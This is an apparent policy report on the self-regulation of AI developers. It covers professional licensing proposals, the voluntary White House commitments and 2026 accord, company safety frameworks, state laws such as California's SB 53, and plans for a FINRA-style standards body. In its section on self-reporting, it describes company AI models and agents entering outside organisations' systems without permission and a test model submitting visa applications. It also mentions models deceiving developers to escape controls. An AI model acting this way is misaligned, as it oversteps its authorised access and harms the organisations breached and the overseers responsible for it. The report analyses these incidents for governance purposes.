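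INPO's members could not easily leave, and a bad evaluation could reach an insurer or a regulator that could hurt them. Peach Bottom is the best evidence that this mattered, because INPO knew about the plant's problems long before the shutdown but lacked a way to make the utility act.

Utilities also found it unusually easy to cooperate. Most had local monopolies in 1979, so they didn't lose customers by helping another plant. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that the oil industry has many more companies, more varied technology, and executives who worry about revealing trade secrets. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* adds that collective action by oil companies raises antitrust concerns that are less of a problem for regulated utilities. Competition may not rule out cooperation, though, since INPO's members kept sharing safety information after deregulation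 made some of them rivals.

INPO also does not lobby or promote nuclear power. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, by contrast, both ran Responsible Care and protected its members from outside intervention. In offshore drilling, the American Petroleum Institute recommended voluntary safety practices and for years opposed a rule that would have required safety management systems. The oil-spill commission recommended that the industry police itself, but only as a supplement to government regulation.

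INPO had all these advantages at once, so its record can't show which were essential. A change at the NRC may provide a better test. At a conference in March 2026, the NRC's executive director for operations said the agency was considering "some pretty ambitious updates to the oversight process" because plants had performed so well for so long (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026). The plants achieved that performance under close federal inspection, and nobody yet knows whether INPO can maintain it with less.

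## Proposals to license AI developers as a profession

Several academics have proposed licensing the individuals who build AI, so that an engineer who did dangerous work could lose the right to practise, as a doctor can. The programmes set up by auditors, nuclear operators and chemical companies judged whole companies rather than individuals. Lawyers and doctors who use AI are already licensed, but most countries let software engineers work without a licence, so licensing AI developers would mean creating a licensed profession.

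### Sharma's proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, set out a full plan for licensing AI developers in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Sharma blames much of the harm from AI on bad engineering. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, developers built hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients and predict the disease's spread, some within four weeks. Researchers who examined 62 of the diagnostic and prognostic models found none fit for clinical use. Sharma thinks engineers would have hesitated to sell such tools to hospitals if basic errors had counted as malpractice.

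Under the proposal, anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence:

- A federal board would issue it. Practitioners and lay people would both sit on the board, and a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards in case engineers went easy on colleagues.
- The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Training a model would, but Sharma leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the result would too.
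- Applicants would need to show competence, and accredited degrees would have to teach safety, security and ethics.
- The profession would write detailed technical standards. Sharma's model is American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years.
- People harmed by careless work could sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never been customers.
- Disciplinary tribunals could fine engineers, order retraining, or suspend or revoke a licence.

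Sharma also wants the licence to limit what employers can demand. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently, and AI engineers could refuse orders on the same grounds. An unlicensed engineer can refuse too, but the company can give the job to someone else. If the law required a licence, the replacement would risk the same penalty for carrying out the order.

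The plan is better suited to preventing careless product development than to governing frontier AI. Sharma would exempt research laboratories and open-source projects from licensing, though other rules might cover them. But a developer can run a powerful model internally before selling it, and anyone can download an open model. Incompetence is also probably a smaller problem at companies that can hire the field's best engineers. Their staff may know how to test a model properly but not get the time.

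### Malpractice without a licence

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, asked the narrower question of when courts should judge AI developers by the standard they apply to doctors and lawyers. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may find a whole industry's habits unreasonable. In a malpractice case, it may ask only whether the professional departed from the profession's customs.

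Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, would reserve this deference for work that meets three conditions. It must depend on judgment because the science is uncertain, sometimes cause serious harm even when done well, and be essential to society.

AI development largely meets the first two conditions. Developers choose a model's structure and training settings partly by trial and error, and even competent work produces models that make harmful mistakes. But in 2024 Choi doubted that AI was essential, and so favoured strict liability for the time being. Under strict liability, which American law applied to early aviation, developers would pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. AI has become more important since 2024, but many doctors' daily use of it doesn't prove that they depend on it.

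The choice of standard affects whether victims are compensated. Suppose a model causes $1 million of damage although its developers tested it as thoroughly as anyone in the industry does. Under strict liability, the victim can recover the full amount. Under ordinary negligence, the victim can recover if a jury decides that the whole industry tests too little. Under the malpractice standard, the victim probably recovers nothing.

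Sharma counts this protection for diligent engineers as an advantage of becoming a profession. The protection serves the public only if the customs are good, and a few developers racing one another could easily settle on lax ones. Sharma relies on the mandatory standards to prevent this, since they would replace the companies' own customs.

Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether an occupation must be licensed for malpractice law to apply to it. Sharma expects courts not to apply the malpractice standard to an unlicensed occupation. Choi considers a licence neither necessary nor sufficient, because courts first applied the standard to doctors and lawyers when their education and ethics rules were still unsettled. *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* reports that courts have so far consistently excluded software developers from the standard. Choi also questions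 whether society should trust AI developers to govern themselves when many of the field's leaders believe self-governance cannot work.

### Is AI development enough like medicine?

The main objection to treating AI development as a profession is that it lacks the conditions that made professional ethics effective in medicine. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) identifies four missing conditions.

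The most basic difference between medicine and AI development is that AI developers lack a common aim. Doctors may disagree about treatment, but they share the goal of improving the patient's health and owe the patient a legal duty. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. The company, its customers and the people its systems affect may all want different things, and the company's main duty is to its shareholders. Hospitals also face commercial pressure, but strict rules protect their patients from it.

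AI development lacks long-tested norms. Codes of medical ethics developed over centuries and changed after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines, build systems for almost any purpose, and may never learn whom their decisions harmed. This makes it hard to define what a good AI developer does.

Medicine has established ways to turn principles into decisions, including ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents. A developer who is told to make a system "fair" has much less guidance. Sharma gives the example of COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. But among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher score. Researchers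 showed that the system could not be fair in both senses at once, so someone had to choose between them.

The last gap is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued and can lose their licence, but the main computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, can only expel a member, who can still work. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) makes much the same comparison with medicine. It describes a study of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers that found no evidence that the ACM's code of ethics influenced their decisions. Mittelstadt cites a wider review, which found that codes reduce misconduct only when an organisation's culture supports them and someone enforces them.

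These objections count more against ethics codes than against licences, because any lack of accountability among developers is a reason to license them. Mittelstadt criticised declarations of principle, of which there were at least 84 by 2019, but suggested that licensing the developers of high-risk AI might be necessary. Corrêa and colleagues also wanted governments to regulate developers as a profession.

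Sharma responds to the lack of norms among AI developers by arguing that other professions built theirs deliberately. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons who dropped an instrument would keep using it without sterilising it. After a wave of malpractice suits, doctors campaigned for compulsory licences, and medical schools lengthened their courses and introduced demanding entrance exams. On this account, licensing helped produce medicine's high standards, so AI developers don't need to have such standards before licensing begins.

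Licensing could help establish professional norms among AI developers, but it can't give them a shared aim comparable to serving a patient, which even badly trained doctors had in 1850. Medicine's reform also took decades.

Auditing is a closer parallel because auditors owe a duty to investors who don't pay them. But Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows how weak that duty can be when the client is lucrative.

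### The exam that 81 people took

The United States has already tried to license software engineers. Texas became the first state to do so in 1998, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). NSPE then helped develop a dedicated exam, which candidates could first take in 2013.

Few people took the software engineering licence exam. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering licence exams, counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings. In April 2017, the software exam had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES decided in February 2018 to discontinue the software exam and scheduled the last sitting for April 2019.

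Engineers had little reason to take the software engineering licensing exam. Tim Miller, who ran exam services at NCEES, told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating software engineering. Candidates also had to pass a general engineering exam first, and IEEE-USA noted that many competent software engineers lacked the background for it.

These figures show that few engineers will seek a licence they don't need, which doesn't mean that a compulsory licence would fail. Far fewer people would take the bar exam if they could practise law without it. But state boards could have done more to regulate software work and seem to have had little interest in doing so, which suggests that a compulsory licence would be hard to introduce.

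*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) reports that every Canadian province and territory reserves the title "software engineer" for licence holders, but each regulates the work differently. It adds that Canada's national engineering body has found regulation troublesome because software engineering overlaps with ordinary software development. An AI licence would run into the same difficulty. If it protected only a title, a company could avoid it by calling its engineers researchers.

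### Licensing the people who sign

NiFhaolain and colleagues propose licensing only the people who approve AI systems, which would avoid much of this problem. The law would require an "AI Architect" to sign off certain systems at several stages of development and use, and to vouch for any explanation of how those systems reach decisions. Other staff could work without a licence. Governments could begin by requiring an AI Architect for the systems they buy.

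*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, July 2026) includes a smaller proposal in its plan for a supervised self-regulatory organisation. Each frontier AI developer would name safety officers, and those who sign off required safety evaluations might need a licence from the new body. Officers from all the companies would also form a standing committee. Thomas hopes these measures would give officers a professional community outside their company, as lawyers and actuaries have, and a credential they could take to another employer.

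The table compares these two proposals with Sharma's.

| | AI engineers | AI Architects | Safety officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the licence? | Anyone who builds commercial AI products | Those who sign off certain AI systems | Those who sign off required evaluations at frontier developers |
| Who issues it? | A federal board | A regulator created by law | An industry body under government supervision |
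| Who can hold them to account? | Tribunals, and courts in malpractice suits | The regulator, and courts in negligence suits | Not specified beyond "personal accountability" |
| What if the employer objects? | They can refuse to commit malpractice | Their professional duty comes first, and the law protects them from dismissal | Their committee can raise risks directly with the industry body's board |

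Signing off on an evaluation is a specific act by a named person, so it is much easier to police than "AI engineering". American judges could punish lawyers quickly for fabricated citations partly because someone had signed each brief. Thomas's version would also be easy to start, because few companies train frontier models.

But a safety officer who has no power to refuse to sign could end up taking the blame for the company's decisions, as Smith and colleagues feared health professionals would for faulty AI. Thomas does not say whether a company could dismiss an officer for refusing to sign, or what an officer would have to do to lose the licence. The protection from dismissal that NiFhaolain and colleagues propose for AI Architects would fill the first gap.

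### Would a licence have helped the staff who resigned?

Some staff resigned from AI companies over safety in autumn 2026. Whether a licence would have helped them depends on what they objected to.

Suppose the rules require four weeks of testing, and a manager tells a safety officer to approve a model after one week. A licensed officer could refuse, report the order to the licensing body and, if the law allowed it, challenge a dismissal. The company would struggle to find another officer willing to sign. An unlicensed employee can only comply, argue or leave. Mittelstadt observes that employees who put the public interest ahead of their company's often suffer serious personal consequences.

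A licence would be much less useful to someone who thought the company was wrong to build such powerful models at all. If the tests met the rules, the officer would have no professional ground for refusing to sign. Professions sometimes reject a whole kind of work, as the AMA does in forbidding doctors to assist in torture, and Sharma hopes AI engineers would do the same. But the engineers would have to condemn their employers' core work, and many of them presumably believe in it.

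The portable credential wouldn't have changed much either. People who leave a leading AI company can probably find work without one, and few other employers train frontier models. A licence might even have made it harder to speak out if it imposed a duty of confidentiality like a lawyer's.

### One licence and hundreds of decisions

Professional discipline works best when one person made the decision that caused the harm, as when a lawyer cites an invented case in a court filing. Hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model, and their employer decides what they work on and how long they have.

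Mittelstadt notes that faults in AI systems can rarely be traced to a single team member. Suppose a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers. One team left hacking manuals in the training data. Another trained the model to refuse such requests and thought that was enough. A third cut its tests short to meet a launch date that executives had set. Each choice may have been defensible by itself, so it's unclear who should lose a licence.

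Sharma proposes holding the final approver responsible for everyone's work. The precedent is the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee concluded that the engineer who approves a design with their seal is responsible for all of it.

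Requiring a licensed developer to sign off on each model would give a tribunal someone to judge. But nobody can predict everything a model will do the way an engineer can calculate how much weight a walkway will bear. As Choi explains, developers choose the data and settings, and the training process then generates the model without further intervention. If a tribunal punished the approver for every bad outcome, it would often be punishing bad luck, and few people would agree to sign. If it punished only departures from accepted practice, it would seldom address the company's decisions about how much time and money to spend on safety. Executives make many of those decisions, and they could stay outside the licensing system by having a subordinate sign.

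Disciplining an engineer also has little effect on the company, since suspending one person doesn't take a dangerous model off the market. Mittelstadt warned that professional ethics can draw attention to unethical individuals and away from "the collective failure of unethical organisations". But NiFhaolain and colleagues reasonably argue that because companies exist partly to shield people from personal liability, an individual inside the company should be liable as well as the company itself.

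Licensing individual auditors did not prevent the Enron scandal, and Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee audit firms. Licences for AI safety staff would need similar support from a body that can examine the developer and stop a release.

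## Voluntary commitments by frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers made their first joint safety promises before American bar associations told lawyers how to use AI. On 21 July 2023, 233 days after ChatGPT's release, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. California's bar published its guidance 118 days later. Nobody could enforce the companies' commitments, whereas the bar's guidance interpreted binding duties. Developers have made several more rounds of promises since then, and there are now more than three years of evidence on whether they keep them.

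### The White House commitments of 2023

The first seven companies to make the commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Crowell & Moring, *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*, 2023). Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple brought the total to 16 in July 2024.

The developers made eight commitments: to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made images and audio, publish what their models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as detecting cancer.

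The first seven companies limited these promises to models more powerful than any on the market at the time. A company behind its rivals could therefore release a new model that the promises did not cover. The September version closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association that is the developers' nearest equivalent to the American Bar Association. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on safety practices and gives members a way to share information about risks.

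### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the 2023 promises. It scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, for 480 scores in all. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the question asked.

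For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and indicate that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole group resolved the disagreements.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it signed a year after most of the others. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with its scores for individual companies.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

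These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish evidence, and companies have good reason to keep some security details private. The scoring was generous in other places. Companies that don't make images or audio got full marks for labelling them, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92.2%.

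Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. This gap doesn't show that the Forum improved its members' behaviour, because companies that already did more safety work may have been more likely to join. Wang and colleagues suspect a similar selection effect among the companies that signed first, which averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the September group. Selection also affected Responsible Care, though there dirtier companies tended to join.

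*MIT Technology Review* published an earlier review on the commitments' first anniversary. Its reporter, Melissa Heikkilä, asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on testing and labelling but less on sharing information and on reports from outsiders. The two reviews largely agree, though they used different methods.

Neither shows how much of this work the companies would have done without the commitments. For instance, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. The White House had not created a way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report within about six months of making such commitments.

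### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The total later rose to 20, according to Longterm Wiki. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

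This went much further than the 2023 promises because it committed companies to stop in some circumstances. A month after the deadline, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Each company wrote its own framework and could change it. OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 to let itself relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

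Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the firm commitment to pause alone and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

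The revisions had some merits. The companies made them openly, which is better than quietly breaching the original commitments, and Anthropic's new version added regular public reports on risk. The companies had also written their first frameworks when they knew much less about the models they were trying to govern.

Still, both companies gave their rivals' behaviour as a reason for weakening a promise, which a lawyer cannot do. If one law firm stops checking its citations, other firms must still check theirs, because the licensing body imposes the duty on all of them. A developer that makes a burdensome promise alone has no such protection. Anthropic's argument may well be correct, but it is a reason not to rely on individual promises, since the pressure to abandon one is greatest when a competitor is behaving dangerously.

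### Developers reporting on themselves

In the summer of 2026, developers had to disclose that their own models had entered real outside systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google confirmed that its model had also entered outside systems without permission (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, Indian Express, 2026).

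| Developer | Incident | Who disclosed or confirmed it | When it was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | OpenAI | By 6 August |
| Anthropic | Models entered outside systems in four cases | Anthropic | 30 July to 9 September |
| Meta | A model entered another company's systems during a test | Meta | By 6 August |
| Google | A model entered three companies' systems | Google | September |
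| Anthropic | A test model submitted visa applications | A State Department spokesman | By 13 October |

The companies deserve some credit for disclosing or confirming most of the incidents themselves. They also had a practical reason to do so, because when a model breaks into another organisation's computers, that organisation may notice and go public first.

It is harder to judge whether they disclosed quickly, because a company that reports voluntarily decides how long to investigate before it tells anyone. Anthropic's four cases became public over 41 days. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the company's models had behaved recklessly but had not tried to conceal what they did. That assessment is frank, but Anthropic was judging its own case, whereas a court makes the findings when a lawyer files fake citations.

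Self-reporting worked much worse for warnings than for incidents. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns staff raised months before the company's models broke into outside systems. The newspaper had seen company emails. A company has little reason to publish a warning that leads to no visible accident, although the warning may be more useful to outsiders than an incident report.

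The voluntary commitments contain no penalties, and the consequences came from outside them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated California's law on computer access, and they argue that the agents' autonomy does not free the company from responsibility. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits may become a strong incentive, but they are slow, and a court has to decide how laws written for human hackers apply to a model.

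### The accord of September 2026

Federal officials had already begun their own voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June let developers give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no power to approve or block a release. On 4 August the White House met the companies to discuss how the reviews would work. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that there was no plan to publish the details.

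Secrecy makes a voluntary promise much weaker, because outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates urged President Trump on 9 September to release the White House AI framework to the public.

The next agreement was public. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Duball gives its four-point plan the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Under it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

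- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

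The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to do this through an industry body. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had made the 2023 commitments and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories left room for future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", a phrase Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also used. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

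The four points closely resemble how large companies check their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee. Securities law backs that system, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors. The accord has no equivalent inspector. Its auditors report to the board, so a company could receive a damning assessment without the public learning of it.

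### From promises to dates

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The director, Jay Clayton, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which may help explain the interest in auditors.

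According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force took its first action in response to visa applications that Anthropic's test model had submitted. By mid-October, it had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). However, the accord gives the task force no penalty to impose on companies that don't report incidents.

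The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control and accountability of models.

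The task force met the six signatories on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, and the companies accepted the accord's first deadlines. SpaceX now represented xAI. The table is based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
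| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These promises are easier to check than those of 2023. In January, anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas "advancing AI safety research" was too vague to verify. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due.

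The standards are also internal. If each company sets its own, an auditor could certify that a developer follows modest rules, a weakness that Responsible Care's certificates shared. The commitment to hold a board meeting is weaker still, because the companies said only that they would "aim" to do so, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

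Developers have continued to make new pledges. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles. The principles grew out of a meeting to which King Charles had invited developers two months earlier.

### Three states turn frameworks into law

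California chose legislation a year before the accord. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, which could have mattered to the OpenAI staff whose warnings went unheeded.

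The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. The developer still writes the framework, but following it once it is published is now a legal duty instead of a promise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

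*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed assessment of California's first year under SB 53. It explains the law as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies a way to verify it. Over the year, previously hypothetical dangers became documented events, including models that found unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission.

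Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but say California still needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. People able to do this work are in demand. Since contributing to the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

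The concern about incident reports is justified, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the categories in the definition require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can also qualify, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that gets into another company's systems and does little damage probably doesn't qualify. The 15-day reporting deadline may therefore not have applied to most of the incidents that alarmed the public in 2026.

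SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework, but a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally less than two months after the law took effect.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine. But the fines alone would not deter a developer that expects to gain a great deal from an early release.

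The sponsors of the three laws saw the summer's incidents as a reason for states to act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), published on 3 September, they called the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Federal politics could still affect their laws. Duball reports that Congress has tried before to override state AI rules, that Trump still opposes federal legislation, and that Congress is deadlocked over what a national law would contain.

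The accord's signatories are due to have external auditors at least a year before Illinois law requires them. A company that misses the accord's deadline will have broken a promise to the White House, but not the law.

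## Plans for an industry standards body modelled on FINRA

The White House accord of September 2026 left AI companies to write their own standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a body to write common standards. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private self-regulatory organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA's rules bind brokers by law, and a federal agency supervises it and can overrule it. According to press reports, the companies' body would have no government supervisor, and without legislation it could not bind a developer that declined to join.

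### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm that wants to deal with the American public must join FINRA, and its brokers must also register. They have no alternative to FINRA, whereas a public company can choose between the rules of the New York Stock Exchange and those of Nasdaq, which also regulate themselves. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees. That is almost as much as the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it.

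FINRA's staff examine how members operate and investigate suspected violations. The penalties are fines, repayments to customers, suspensions and permanent bars. Barring an individual works much like disbarring a lawyer, because no member firm may then employ that person as a broker. FINRA governs both companies and individuals, whereas a state bar disciplines individuals and the nuclear operators' institute inspects companies. Anyone FINRA penalises can appeal internally, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

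FINRA writes rules on matters from staff supervision to money laundering, but the SEC has final authority over them. A major revision goes through public comment and often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it.

Federal control over self-regulation in the securities industry used to be looser. Stock exchanges governed their members long before Congress created the SEC in 1934, and the New York Stock Exchange made its members charge fixed minimum commissions until 1975. That year the SEC abolished the fixed rates, and Congress gave it much more power over all these self-regulatory bodies. They had to submit proposed rule changes to the SEC, which could also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" their existing rules. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the New York exchange's enforcement arm,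 so it has always been subject to these powers.

### From a student's article to a draft executive order

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026, two months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Thomas wanted every leading developer to follow the same rules, so that none would lose customers to a less careful rival by obeying them. Under his proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, could run the scheme once Congress made membership compulsory and gave the Forum legal powers and a supervisor.

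The government then gave developers another reason to want settled rules. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, according to Thomas. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance. Google's framework adopted FINRA's structure under the name "FARO".

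In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the plan that attracted the most support. As Kahn (2026) describes it in *A FINRA for AI?*, leading developers would fund a body to write tests, decide which models counted as "frontier" and examine those models for dangers. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, whose developers publish models for anyone to download. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the industry down if necessary.

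Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, has generally opposed regulating technology companies but thought the plan better than direct government regulation. Kahn considers the plan politically astute because it would be voluntary at first and cost taxpayers nothing.

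Within days, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, carried by Claims Journal, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing, and the SEC would supervise the new body. Three experts wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration could soon agree.

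A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account of the same events, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the failure to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. Both accounts summarise the same story in The Information, so they don't corroborate each other. But *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

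Much of this history rests on people whom reporters did not name.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Thomas proposes an AI version of FINRA | Published article |
| June | Google adopts the FINRA structure | Published framework, as Thomas describes it |
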